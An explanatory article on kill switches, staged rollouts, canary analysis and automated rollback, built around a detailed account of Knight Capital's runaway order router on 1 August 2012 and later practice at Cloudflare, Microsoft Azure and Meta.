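# Kill switches and automated rollback in software operations, from Knight Capital to AI deployments

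## What has to happen for running software to be stopped

A kill switch is a control that engineers prepare in advance so they can quickly stop a function or a whole system without a new deployment. Rollback returns a system to an earlier version of its code, configuration, data or model. Companies that run websites, payment services and trading systems use both when their software starts to do harm. They also use methods that limit how many people or transactions a bad change can reach. Much of the harm begins with a change the company itself made. *Canarying Releases* traces a majority of Google's incidents to pushes of new programs or settings. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a sample policy for operations teams, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes.

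### Code, configuration, deployment and release

Production servers are the machines that serve real users, as opposed to those programmers use to write and test code. A large service may run thousands of them, each with its own copy of the program, and a load balancer sends each incoming request to one of them. Because the copies are separate, some machines can run a new version while the rest keep the old one.

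Code is the instructions that programmers write and install. Configuration is the settings and data that the running program reads, such as price limits, the addresses of other machines, or which functions are turned on. A configuration change alters those settings or data without installing new code.

Deployment installs new code on production machines, and release makes the change take effect for users. The two used to happen together. In the older practice that O'Reilly's *Deploy* describes, a company bundled the changes of a quarter or a year, took the application offline outside working hours, installed the bundle and reopened, giving everybody the new version at once. Many companies now install code that does nothing for users until somebody turns it on. Kitchen Soap's *convincing management that cooperation and collaboration was worth it* (2012) describes how engineers at the photo-sharing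 site Flickr put a redesigned homepage through a "dark launch", running it in production out of users' sight, ten days before they launched it for real by flipping a switch.

Installing code on a large fleet can take minutes or longer, since every machine has to receive a copy. Changing a setting is much quicker. If 5,000 servers each fetch their settings from a central store every ten seconds, a new value takes effect on all of them within about ten seconds, without an install or restart. A good off switch needs this speed, but it also means that a wrong value can break every machine before anyone has checked the monitoring graphs.

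### What each control can and cannot do

In a staged rollout, operators apply a change to successively larger shares of machines or users and check the results between stages. A canary release is a small first stage. Operators compare its behaviour with that of unchanged machines before extending the change. Staged rollouts limit how many users a fault affects, provided that the early stages run long enough and get enough traffic to reveal it. A canary run at a quiet hour can miss a slowdown that appears only under heavy load. The method is also harder to use for software on customers' own computers and phones, according to *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's site, because the supplier has less control over when each customer upgrades.

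A feature flag is a setting that a program reads while running to choose between two code paths. Flickr's *Flipping Out* gives the example of an imaginary feature named unicorn polo. If the setting is true, the site runs the new code; otherwise it does "the current boring stuff". A flag controls only the code that programmers have put behind it. Fowler (2010), in *Feature Flag*, warns that a programmer may forget to wrap part of a new feature, leaving that part visible to users when the flag is off.

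Many kill switches are flags that operators turn off in an emergency so that the program stops running the faulty code. Others halt a whole system. Both kinds only stop the activity. The faulty code remains on the machines, any data it damaged remains damaged, and users go without the function until someone repairs it.

A rollback restores an earlier state, so users get a working function back. MongoDB's *Safe Software Deployments* treats a rollback as a kind of deployment. The old version has to reach every machine and start serving traffic, so a rollback is often slower than a switch. The old version also has to work with the current data. IMVU, an online chat company, could reverse new code in minutes, but a change to the structure of its database took two days to apply. jmason.ie's *Continuous deployment* (2009) quotes an engineer who called the change "not something you roll back from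 lightly".

Some engineers distrust quick rollback altogether. Dan McKinley argues in *You Can't Have a Rollback Button* that the button changes the code people write, because developers who wrongly believe they can undo a mistake quickly will take more foolish risks. He also argues that people will use an easily reached button carelessly in a panic, and he would have developers practise small corrections instead. He argues from experience and offers no measurements, but his objection is persuasive for any team that has never checked which changes its rollback command can reverse.

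Neither a kill switch nor a rollback undoes the effects that software has already had outside the system. If a mailing program sends 40,000 customers the wrong bill, a kill switch stops it from sending more and a rollback restores the version that computed bills correctly, but somebody still has to write to the 40,000 customers. Executed trades, duplicate payments and private data that a stranger has downloaded also have to be dealt with separately.

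### How much harm a fault does before it stops

A rough sum shows what each control contributes:

harm ≈ (harm rate at full exposure) × (share exposed) × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act) + harm that remains after the stop

The three times add up to the time to stop, which runs from the first harm until the harm ends. Google's engineers use much the same quantities. In *Are your SLOs realistic?*, Sachto (2022) asks teams to estimate, for each risk, the time to detection, the time to repair, the share of users affected and the frequency of failure. Her time to repair starts when a person sees the alert. The time to stop splits that period into deciding and acting, because automation can remove nearly all of the deciding time but only part of the acting time. It leaves out frequency because it describes a single incident.

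In a hypothetical service, a bad change causes 10,000 failures a minute when every user has it. The team might release it to everyone or to 1% of users, and might take 30 minutes or 5 minutes to stop it.

| | 30 minutes to stop | 5 minutes to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100% exposed | 300,000 failures | 50,000 failures |
| 1% exposed | 3,000 failures | 500 failures |

The worst case produces 600 times as many failures as the best. Lower exposure accounts for a factor of 100 and a faster response for a factor of 6, so a team that could make only one improvement here should start with the small first stage.

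Whether the improvement is worth the effort depends on how much reliability the operators have promised. They state the promise as a service-level objective (SLO), for instance that 99.9% of requests will succeed over four weeks. Suppose the invented service handles 10,000 requests a minute and the fault breaks every request that reaches the new version. The service receives about 403 million requests in four weeks, so the objective allows about 403,000 failures. The 30-minute outage at full exposure uses about three quarters of that allowance, and the five-minute canary uses about a tenth of one percent. Taylor (2019) makes a similar distinction in *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*. A service with an objective of 90% may manage well enough with releasing to everyone at once, while at 99.95% it may be time to invest in gradual rollouts and automatic rollbacks.

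The calculation treats harm as proportional to exposure, which is reasonably accurate for failed web requests. In Google's version, 20% of requests fail on 5% of traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. Google notes that this assumes uniform load. Harm is no longer proportional to exposure when one machine can do unlimited damage. A single server that writes to a database shared by all the others, or that sends orders to an outside market, may make up 1% of the fleet and cause nearly all of the loss. For such a system, "share exposed" has to mean the share of the capacity to do harm rather than the share of machines.

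Detection often takes longer than expected. Sachto gives the example of an alert that depends on a log system with a five-minute delay, which adds five minutes to every incident. She suggests adding 30 minutes to the estimate where noisy alerts overload the staff. Automation can cut the time to decide almost to zero. In an automated rollback, a monitoring rule starts the reversal without a person deciding at that moment. A pre-set limit is a threshold that operators fix in advance and that automatically blocks or stops any activity that crosses it. Acting still takes time, though. In Sachto's example, an automatic diversion of traffic to another region takes a while to have its effect.

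She also advises teams to stop the effect on users first and look for the cause afterwards, since rolling back is usually much faster than writing and installing a repaired version. At IMVU, a new version had to pass nine minutes of automatic tests before engineers could push it to the website. In the invented service at full exposure, that wait would add 90,000 failures to those that occurred while somebody looked for the bug.

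Once the harm has happened, a faster stop does not reduce the last term of the sum. If the 500 failures in the best case are pages that did not load, users reload them and the last term is close to zero. But if they are payments that went out twice, the company has to arrange 500 refunds, and some recipients may not return the money.

### The practices before 2012

These methods predate Knight Capital's loss of more than $400 million on 1 August 2012, though they are often described as a response to it. The trading firm lost the money through faulty software that it could not promptly stop. Programmers in the 1980s already chose between code paths when they built a program, according to O'Reilly's *Managing Feature Flags*, and for decades they have used command-line options and environment variables to choose at run time. Frequent deployment also predates the loss. In his remarks on Humble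 and Farley's *Continuous Delivery* (2010), Fowler recalls visiting a team at a Swiss insurance company in the late 1990s that deployed its software into production every night.

The clearest early account of automated rollback comes from IMVU. *Continuous deployment and continuous learning*, published by Startup Lessons Learned on 10 February 2009, reproduced part of a post by Timothy Fitz, an IMVU engineer, who wrote that the company deployed new code fifty times a day on average and had worked this way for years. The post that jmason.ie quoted two days later describes the steps. A script copied the new code to hundreds of machines and recorded their load, processor use and error counts as a baseline. It then switched a small subset of the machines to the new code by changing a symbolic link, a pointer to the copy of the site that the server should use. It repeated the measurements after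 one minute. If they were worse by a statistically significant amount, the script rolled the change back without human approval. Otherwise, it switched the remaining machines and kept monitoring for another five minutes.

The scheme combined a staged rollout, a canary release and an automated rollback in a handful of shell scripts, more than three years before Knight's loss. Because its first stage was short, it could miss faults that were slow to show in the measurements. With the invented service's failure rate and a subset of 1%, a fault that began at once but took four minutes to show would cause 100 failures in the first minute. It would cause another 30,000 in the next three minutes, because every machine would then have the new code.

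In *Flipping Out*, published on 2 December 2009, Flickr described how its engineers put all their code, finished or not, on the production servers several times a day and used flags to keep unfinished features turned off. Launching a feature meant changing one "false" to "true" for code that had been there for months. The engineers also used "flippers" to turn features on for individual users. Humble and Farley's book, published by Addison-Wesley on 27 July 2010, describes canary releases. By 16 March 2012, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2012) was using the term "production immune system" for software that tracks each change and automatically reverses those that hurt key measures such as revenue. Thoughtworks said the technique requires solid metrics and automated A/B deployment, in which two versions run side by side for comparison.

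Descriptions of flags, canaries and automatic reversal had all been published before August 2012, and anyone who looked could have copied them. It is much less clear how many firms had done so. The early accounts come from consumer websites, where a bad deployment meant losing page views and some revenue, and most are by engineers who had helped build the systems they describe. They don't show what brokers did at the time.

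Later developments mainly brought wider use and more automation. According to O'Reilly's book on flags, many organisations now routinely put every product change behind a flag and release it gradually, for example to their own staff, then to 5% of ordinary users, and eventually to 100%. Teams now monitor active users and sales as well as processor load and response time. But the book credits only "pioneering organizations" with using those measures to control rollout and rollback automatically.

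Engineers at Instagram automated their rollouts gradually. Their rollout script originally asked a person whether to accept the proposed version, start the canary and continue to the full fleet, and the person normally answered yes each time. The engineers then let an automation server answer, at first only while they watched it from their desks.

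## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker and market maker in Jersey City, New Jersey. Market makers quote prices at which they will buy and sell shares, and earn the difference. In 2011 and 2012 Knight's trading for itself and its customers made up about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that no customer had asked for.

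The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) case against the firm. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings, so they were not tested in court. The findings are still much more detailed than the firm's own statements of August 2012, and they correct some early news reports that relied on unnamed sources.

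### How the router lost count

The fault lay in SMARS, an automated program that sent Knight's orders to exchanges and other trading venues. Other parts of Knight's system passed it a "parent" order, for example to buy 1,000 shares for a customer. A single venue may not have that many shares on offer at a good price, so SMARS could split the parent into smaller "child" orders, such as 300 shares from one exchange, 500 from another and 200 from a third. The system has to count the shares bought and stop sending child orders once the total reaches 1,000 and the parent order is complete.

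SMARS, Knight's order router, had an old function called Power Peg, which used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its production servers, where it could still run. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete. Nobody retested it, and the defect had no effect for seven years because Knight was not using the function.

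Without a counter, Power Peg responds to the order for 1,000 shares by buying 1,000, then another 1,000, and so on until somebody stops it. According to the SEC, one part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

The defective code processed 212 parent orders, all small orders from retail customers. They led to about 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, an average of nearly 19,000 trades and 1.9 million shares per customer order. Bloomberg News, citing two unnamed people, reported at the time that the old software had multiplied trades by one thousand, but the SEC's findings describe a loop with no fixed multiple. Later articles often give the figure as 4 million orders, as the SEC (2013) did in its press release, but the settlement order gives 4 million as the number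 of executions and the number of orders only as "millions".

When the trading stopped, Knight had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, meaning shares it now owned. It also had a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning shares it had sold without owning and would have to buy.

### One flag with two meanings

Power Peg was reactivated because of a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the Retail Liquidity Program, which was due to start on 1 August and offered small investors better prices. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) describes the programme as partly an attempt to take business from Knight, which handled many small investors' orders itself. The SEC approved the programme only on 3 July, so firms had about four weeks' notice of the final decision before the launch. At least two competitors said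 they had chosen not to write new software for the launch, according to the New York Times article *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* (2012).

Knight's programmers wrote new SMARS code for the programme and intended to delete Power Peg in the same change. They also reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" sent an order through the new function on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code. The design was therefore safe only if every server had the new code before the first flagged order arrived. A flag with a new name would have removed that condition, because the old code would have ignored it.

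Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and no written procedure required a review, although other groups at Knight did have written deployment procedures.

Knight installed the code in stages over several days, but it could learn little from this about how the new function would behave with real orders, because the exchange's programme did not open until 1 August. All eight servers started to receive flagged orders that morning, so Knight released the change to all of them at once.

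The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the deployment could have prevented the event. A short script that listed the version installed on each of the eight machines would have served the same purpose.

### The e-mails before the opening

Knight had almost an hour and a half of warning before the market opened at 9:30. Some customers had sent orders for pre-market trading, which SMARS processed. From about 8:01 an internal system sent e-mails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of staff. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

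The SEC called the e-mails a potential opportunity to find and fix the problem before the market opened. That is fair, but a reader would also have had to know what Power Peg was, nine years after the firm stopped using it, and realise that an error mentioning it meant a server still had the old code. A useful alert would have gone to the people who had installed the new code, with an instruction to keep the router off the market until somebody could explain the error. Nobody used the e-mails to diagnose the fault after 9:30 either, though the function's name would have narrowed the search considerably.

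### Who saw what during the 45 minutes

The SEC's findings give few clock times after the opening. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened. Knight relied mainly on its technology team to deal with the problem, and the team searched for the cause while the router was still sending orders to the market.

News reports add details about the morning, but on weaker evidence. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) quotes the exchange's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, as saying that the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell. Unnamed Knight employees told the same reporters that some staff had sent alarmed messages to managers in those minutes. A Wall Street Journal passage, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), puts a call from the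 exchange at about 9:35. Sources told Bloomberg News that staff looked through eight sets of software before working out what had happened.

The exchange's trading volume is only a rough, indirect measure of the orders Knight's servers were sending, because it includes other traders' reactions. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared it with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12% above average in the first minute and 116% above by the third. The gap peaked at 9:58, when volume was six times greater than average, and then fell sharply. By 10:15 trading was close to normal.

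It is unclear who stopped Knight's trading. According to *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles*, the exchange shut it down after about 45 minutes, and the Journal's unnamed sources also said the exchange decided to shut the firm off. The SEC refers only to the time when "Knight stopped sending the orders". The exchange might have cut the connection while Knight was also shutting down its router.

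The exchange had little power to act sooner. Most of its measures against erratic trading responded to price swings, but Knight's problem first showed up as high trading volume. The circuit breakers that halt trading in a single stock did not operate during the first 15 minutes of the trading day.

The fault was hard to identify from market data alone. In an early outside theory, the pseudonymous market blogger Tyler Durden passed on a suggestion that Knight had accidentally run a test program on the live market. On this theory, trading dropped suddenly at 9:48 and 9:52 because staff were restarting the system. The SEC found a different cause and mentions no restarts.

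If people at Knight knew of the problem by 9:35, detection took about five of the 45 minutes, and an alarm at the first bad trade would have stopped the trading only about five minutes sooner. They spent the other 40 minutes deciding and acting, and much of that time looking for the source. They could have disconnected the router without knowing why it was malfunctioning.

### The repair that made things worse

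During the search, Knight's staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Many operators would have tried the same thing, since the software was on its first day. But orders with the flag set to "yes" were still arriving, and the flag now started Power Peg on these seven servers as well. If orders were spread evenly, the removal increased the share of flagged orders that went wrong from one in eight to all of them.

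The old version had been harmless in July because no order carried the flag, but orders still carried it after the old code was restored. Removing the new code also made the fault harder to locate. While seven servers were behaving properly and one was not, comparing their output would have pointed to the faulty one.

The SEC doesn't say when the removal took place or how many orders went into the defective code because of it, so its findings aren't enough to calculate how much of the loss the attempted repair caused. The rise in volume up to 9:58 is consistent with a sudden worsening but doesn't prove one.

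### The missing stops

Knight's customer interface, its order management system and the system that executed customers' orders inside the firm all had controls against erroneous orders. But these systems came before SMARS in the chain, and the fault multiplied the orders after they had passed those controls. Another control limited order prices to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but Power Peg could send unwanted orders at ordinary prices, which this limit would not stop. The limit also did not cover orders for the exchange's opening auction that were received before the opening, including the 212 orders.

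The SEC found that Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. For a parent order of 1,000 shares, a separate program would add up the child orders and block any that took the total above 1,000. This would have stopped each loop at about the point where the customer's order was complete, even if nobody knew about Power Peg or the reused flag. Such a check has to keep its own count, since the router's count had failed. It also has to include child orders that are still waiting for a buyer or seller, because they may all be executed a moment later.

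Executions that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled parent order went into a temporary holding account, the 33 Account. This account had a gross position limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to any control that could block orders. The unwanted positions eventually exceeded 3,000 times that amount. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. The firm also had no overall capital limit that would automatically block orders.

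Knight's main risk monitor, a screen called PMON, depended entirely on people watching it. It displayed positions after trades had taken place and raised no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It did not show limits, so a person looking at the 33 Account had to remember its $2 million limit. PMON also lagged and gave inaccurate figures when trading volume was high, as it was that morning.

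Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The SEC did not find that disconnecting was technically impossible. Knight's failure to decide in advance when to disconnect may therefore matter more than where the "off" switch was, which is what newspapers asked.

The SEC notes in a footnote that Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The router had nothing similar, which astonished traders elsewhere. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm until the year before, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two of malfunction would have surprised him. Howard Tai, an analyst of high-speed trading, said that every firm where he had worked had an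 automatic kill switch. Both men were describing their own experience, not surveying the industry.

An earlier, smaller accident could have prompted Knight to look for these gaps. In October 2011 it used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and on Monday morning a trading desk mistakenly kept using the data to generate live price quotes. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It then changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. Its compliance reviews had a similar weakness. The first largely listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked, so it could not identify missing ones.

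A retest in 2005 or a second technician could have prevented this accident, but an output comparison or an enforced position limit would also have contained a different bug with the same effect. Limits on output should come first for a system that can send orders faster than people can read them.

### What an enforced limit might have saved

Sources give different figures for the loss. Knight's first figure, announced on 2 August and reported by The Trade that day, was $440 million before tax. Knight Capital Americas' audited *Statement of Financial Condition* for the end of 2012 gives $457.6 million, and the SEC put the loss at more than $460 million in 2013. None of these sources reconciles the amounts, so the reason for the difference of roughly $20 million is uncertain. The later figures are better to use because they date from after the year-end accounts and the investigation.

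Knight's loss, whether $440 million or $460 million, averages about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, but Knight did not lose money at a steady rate while the router ran. It acquired positions, and the loss became final when it got rid of them. The loss arose partly because Knight had pushed up the prices of shares it was buying and pushed down the prices of those it was selling. Stopping the router halfway through would not necessarily have halved the loss.

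Knight's long and short positions together came to $6.65 billion. Over 45 minutes, they grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit of $2 million would have tripped in about a second. The table applies the same average to higher limits and assumes that the loss was proportional to position size.

| Enforced limit | Time to reach it | Share of the final position | Estimated loss |
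|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | 0.03% | $0.14 million |
| $20 million | 8 seconds | 0.3% | $1.4 million |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | 3% | $14 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | 15% | $69 million |

On this estimate, even a limit 500 times higher than the one Knight had set would have avoided about 85% of the loss. The times are less certain than the losses because exchange volume was only slightly above normal in the first minute. The positions therefore probably grew more slowly at first, and a low limit would have taken longer to trip. If the control received data on each trade five seconds late, Knight could acquire another $12 million of stock at the average rate before the control reacted. PMON lagged at high volume, so a limit connected to it might have performed much worse than the table suggests.

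A $2 million limit might also have stopped the firm on days when nothing serious was wrong. The 33 Account held several types of position, and a burst of executions that the system was slow to match could have pushed it over the limit for a few seconds. If that halted all of SMARS, customers could not have traded through a router that handled about 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares. Knight would have needed to know how often the account passed $2 million on ordinary mornings, which the SEC does not report. It could then have set an alert at $2 million and an automatic stop at perhaps $20 million. By the estimate in the table, stopping at $20 million would have cost Knight about $1.3 million more on 1 August than stopping at $2 million.

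### The sale, the rescue and the penalty

The exchange reviewed 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade. Bloomberg News reported that the exchange had cancelled trades at prices 30% or more away from the price at the start of trading. All other trades stood. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy Knight's accumulated shares at a discount, Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported.

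In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. Some other investors who traded those stocks that morning got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

The loss was about two and a half times Knight's pre-tax earnings for the whole of 2011 ($187.1 million, according to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*). Rexrode (2012), in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*, reported that Knight's shares lost 75% of their value in two days. Large customers, including Vanguard and Fidelity, sent their orders elsewhere. In its notice on the rescue, Knight Capital Group (2012) described a loss of confidence and a liquidity crisis that would have threatened its ability to keep operating.

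On 6 August a group of investors, including Jefferies, Blackstone, TD Ameritrade and the trading firm Getco, put $400 million into Knight to keep it alive. They received preferred stock convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, or roughly $1.50 a share, compared with a closing price of $10.33 on the day before the accident. Their stake came to 73% of the company, according to WatersTechnology's *Knight is a Market Maker Once Again*. Knight and Getco merged on 1 July 2013 to form KCG Holdings. City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* puts the price Getco paid at $1.4 billion.

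On 16 October 2013, the SEC announced a settlement in which Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the accident had cost it. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it deployed software, how it responded to incidents, and whether its capital limits could automatically block orders before they reached the market.

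## Releasing a change to a few first and judging the result

Knight Capital's gradual installation didn't reveal any problems because the new code handled no real orders until launch day. In a useful staged rollout, each stage handles real work, and operators use the results to decide whether to release the change further.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic for other companies' sites, releases new versions of its software this way several times a day. *Code Orange* (2025) describes the system, which the company calls health-mediated deployment. Each team must define in advance the measurements that show whether a deployment of its service has succeeded, the rollout plan, and the steps to take if it fails. New code first handles the traffic of Cloudflare's own employees, then that of growing percentages of customers, starting with those who use the free service. The system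 checks the measurements at every step and automatically starts a rollback if a step fails.

### Choosing the stages

Employees make a good first stage because they can report a fault directly, but they are few and don't use the product as customers do. Free users generate more traffic and use the product in more varied ways, and a failure among them does the company less harm than one among paying customers. Regions differ in their hardware and settings, so a change that works in one may fail in another.

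*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the order in which Microsoft releases changes to its Azure cloud. A change goes first to a staging environment, then to canary and pilot regions, a lightly used region, a busier one, half of the region pairs, and then the other half. One update to Azure's disk service passed the early stages but failed in a region in the south of France, where it exposed a compatibility bug in another component. Although the failure came at a late stage, the staged release limited the damage to three customer subscriptions.

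A plan for a hypothetical service that handles 10,000 requests a second might look like this:

| Stage | Who gets the change | Earliest time to advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employees | After 1 hour |
| 2 | 1% of requests, from free users | After 10 minutes and 40,000 requests |
| 3 | All users in one small region | After 2 hours |
| 4 | Half of the remaining regions | After 24 hours |
| 5 | Everyone | Monitoring continues for 3 days |

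The second stage has a minimum number of requests as well as a minimum time, in case it falls in a quiet hour. The third brings in paying customers, who may use functions that free users don't have. The fourth lasts 24 hours to cover a full daily cycle, including the busiest hour. The whole plan takes a little over a day, which is not unusually slow, since more than a fifth of Azure's rollouts last over 1,000 minutes (nearly 17 hours).

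The plan also needs a rule for each possible result. The change advances if the waiting time is over and no measurement is clearly worse than before. It reverts if something users notice, such as the share of failed requests, has clearly worsened. The rollout pauses if data are missing or the result is borderline. A pause leaves users in the current stage with a possibly faulty version, so it should have a time limit after which the change reverts. Waiting times and error limits will differ between services. Cloudflare lets some teams wait longer between steps and others set stricter error limits, even if these cause more false alarms.

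*Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a rollout tool at Meta that checks a new version after each phase of a deployment and after each small batch within a phase. After each phase, Conveyor waits for health data to accumulate, a period Meta calls the bake time. Within a phase, a second program replaces one small batch of running copies at a time and confirms that they have started properly before moving to the next. A fault that crashes the new version on starting therefore affects one batch, and one that develops more slowly, such as growing memory use, affects one phase.

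An update can also cause an outage even when the new code has no faults, because the running copies of the program have to restart. Grubic and colleagues give the example of a database divided into 500 pieces, with three replicas of each piece spread over 12 copies of the program. A piece becomes unavailable if two of its replicas are down. When Conveyor is due to update copies 1, 2 and 3 in its first phase, the database's controller may let 1 and 3 restart together and make 2 wait until they are back.

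Meta uses Conveyor to manage more than 30,000 deployment pipelines. Of the pipelines for services that run in containers (isolated packages of a program and what it needs to run), 97% need no manual step, up from 12% in early 2018. About 5.4% of deployments fail, most of them in an early phase, but this figure doesn't show how many of the stopped releases were harmless. Developers revert or patch 0.92% of finished deployments by hand, which is a rough guide to how many faults get through. Conveyor also blocks some bad releases before any user sees them. About 14% of the programs waiting for deployment contain known bugs from code they share with other projects.

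### A control group of the same age

Suppose errors on the canary machines double at six in the evening. The new code may be at fault, or the evening rush may have doubled errors everywhere. Operators can tell which by comparing the canary machines with unchanged machines during the same minutes.

Machines that have been running for days are still a poor comparison for a canary that has just restarted. They have had time to fill their caches, which store recent answers so that a program doesn't have to work them out again. The canary's caches start empty, so it will look slow at first even if the code is fine. The bias can also favour the canary if the old version gradually uses up memory, because the canary will look better than its neighbours until it has run as long as they have.

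For this reason, Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*, which announced a canary analysis tool developed by Google and Netflix, recommends a third group, called the baseline. Operators send about 1% of traffic to the canary and start the baseline on new machines with the same code and configuration as production. They leave the rest of production alone. The canary and baseline machines are then the same age, and they should also receive equal amounts of the same kind of traffic.

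Conveyor compares the error rate, speed and user engagement of the updated copies before and after the change, without using a baseline. This is simpler, but anything else that happens in the same minutes can be mistaken for an effect of the release. In *Canary Analysis Service*, an account of Google's internal tool, Davidovič and Beyer (2018) report major differences between before-and-after tests and simultaneous ones, based only on anecdotal experience.

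The comparison may have to cover machines that did not change. A new front end, the part of a service that receives users' requests, can send bad requests that make a back end fail instead. Davidovič and Beyer therefore recommend also comparing a back end that serves the canary front end with one that serves the ordinary front end.

### From measurements to a verdict

Davidovič and Beyer advise operators against comparing everything they record, because most measurements help only with debugging and are poor indicators of a service's health. A good measurement stays stable when the service works and changes drastically when it doesn't. Using only a few also reduces the risk of rejecting a harmless release by chance. If such a release has a 5% chance of failing each of ten unrelated checks, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one.

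Measurements based on the service-level objective are often best, but an objective for the whole service can hide a severe fault in one small component. Percentage changes work badly for measurements that are normally zero, so a fixed limit of one case is better for a rare and serious event, such as one customer seeing another's data.

Spinnaker is a deployment tool that uses Kayenta. Its *How canary judgment works* describes how Kayenta's standard program, which Netflix wrote, judges a canary. The program collects a series of values for each measurement from both groups, such as the average response time in each minute. It drops missing values by default, but operators can have it count them as zero instead. This suits error counts because no record usually means no error. However, a missing record can also mean that the logging has broken, in which case a faulty canary appears to have no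 errors. The canary fails if at least half of all the measurements have no data.

The program then runs a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the values from both groups together and checks whether the canary's tend to be higher or lower than the baseline's. The test doesn't assume that the values follow a bell curve. The program also estimates the typical difference between the groups and calculates a 98% confidence interval, a range of differences compatible with the data. It flags the measurement only if the whole interval lies outside a tolerance band, which extends a quarter of the estimated difference on either side of zero. If the canary is an estimated 8 milliseconds slower, the band runs from −2 to +2 milliseconds, so the program would flag the measurement if the interval were 3 to 13 milliseconds but not if it were 1 to 15.

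The difference must also exceed a threshold the operators set. In one of Spinnaker's examples, they allow responses to become 20% slower. The canary is 23% slower but still passes, because the data are noisy and the interval is wide. A pass therefore means only that the data did not prove the canary was worse, which is weak assurance when the canary gets little traffic.

Finally, the program turns the results into a score from 0 to 100. Suppose the operators give error measurements a weight of 60 and speed measurements a weight of 40. If both error measurements and three of the four speed measurements pass, the score is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 75 = 90. The operators decide which scores count as a pass, a marginal result or a failure. Because an average can hide one very bad result, they can also mark a measurement as critical, which sets the score to zero if that measurement worsens enough. Google's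 tool is stricter and fails the canary if any check fails.

### How many requests a verdict needs

The traffic a canary needs depends on how small a fault the operators want to find. In the hypothetical service, 0.1% of requests normally fail. A bad release doubles this to 0.2%. The operators accept a 5% chance of stopping a harmless release and want a 90% chance of catching the bad one, which statisticians call a power of 90%. They look only for an increase in errors, so the test is one-sided. The number of requests needed in each group is

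n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 0.001 and 0.002, and z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 1.282 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 90%. The result is about 25,700 requests each for the canary and the baseline.

If the canary gets 100 of the 10,000 requests a second, this takes 257 seconds, or 4.3 minutes. The bad release causes about 26 extra failures in that time. It would have caused about 2,570 if everyone had received it.

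Smaller faults take much longer to find. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% requires about 1.8 million requests in each group, which would take five hours at the same rate. A short canary can't reliably catch such a fault, so operators have to look for it in the later, larger stages.

A larger canary gives a result sooner. At 1,000 requests a second, the original test takes 26 seconds and still causes about 26 extra failures, because it needs the same number of requests. The small canary is safer because of delays and because some faults are far worse than a doubling of errors. If the monitoring data arrive two minutes late and the new version fails on every request, the smaller canary causes 12,000 failures during the delay and the larger one causes 120,000.

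### Looking before the test is finished

Most operators will look at the results before the 4.3 minutes are up, and an automatic monitor may check them every few seconds. But the 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single look, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the operators look ten times at even intervals and revert at the first bad result, they will stop about 17% of harmless releases, because each look is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold.

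Developers at Netflix repeatedly ran Kayenta's tests during a release, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022). The tests assumed a fixed sample, so repeating them made false alarms more likely. The paper proposes a sequential test, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often developers check the results. The paper also warns against comparing only averages. A release might make most requests slightly faster and a few intolerably slow, leaving the average unchanged.

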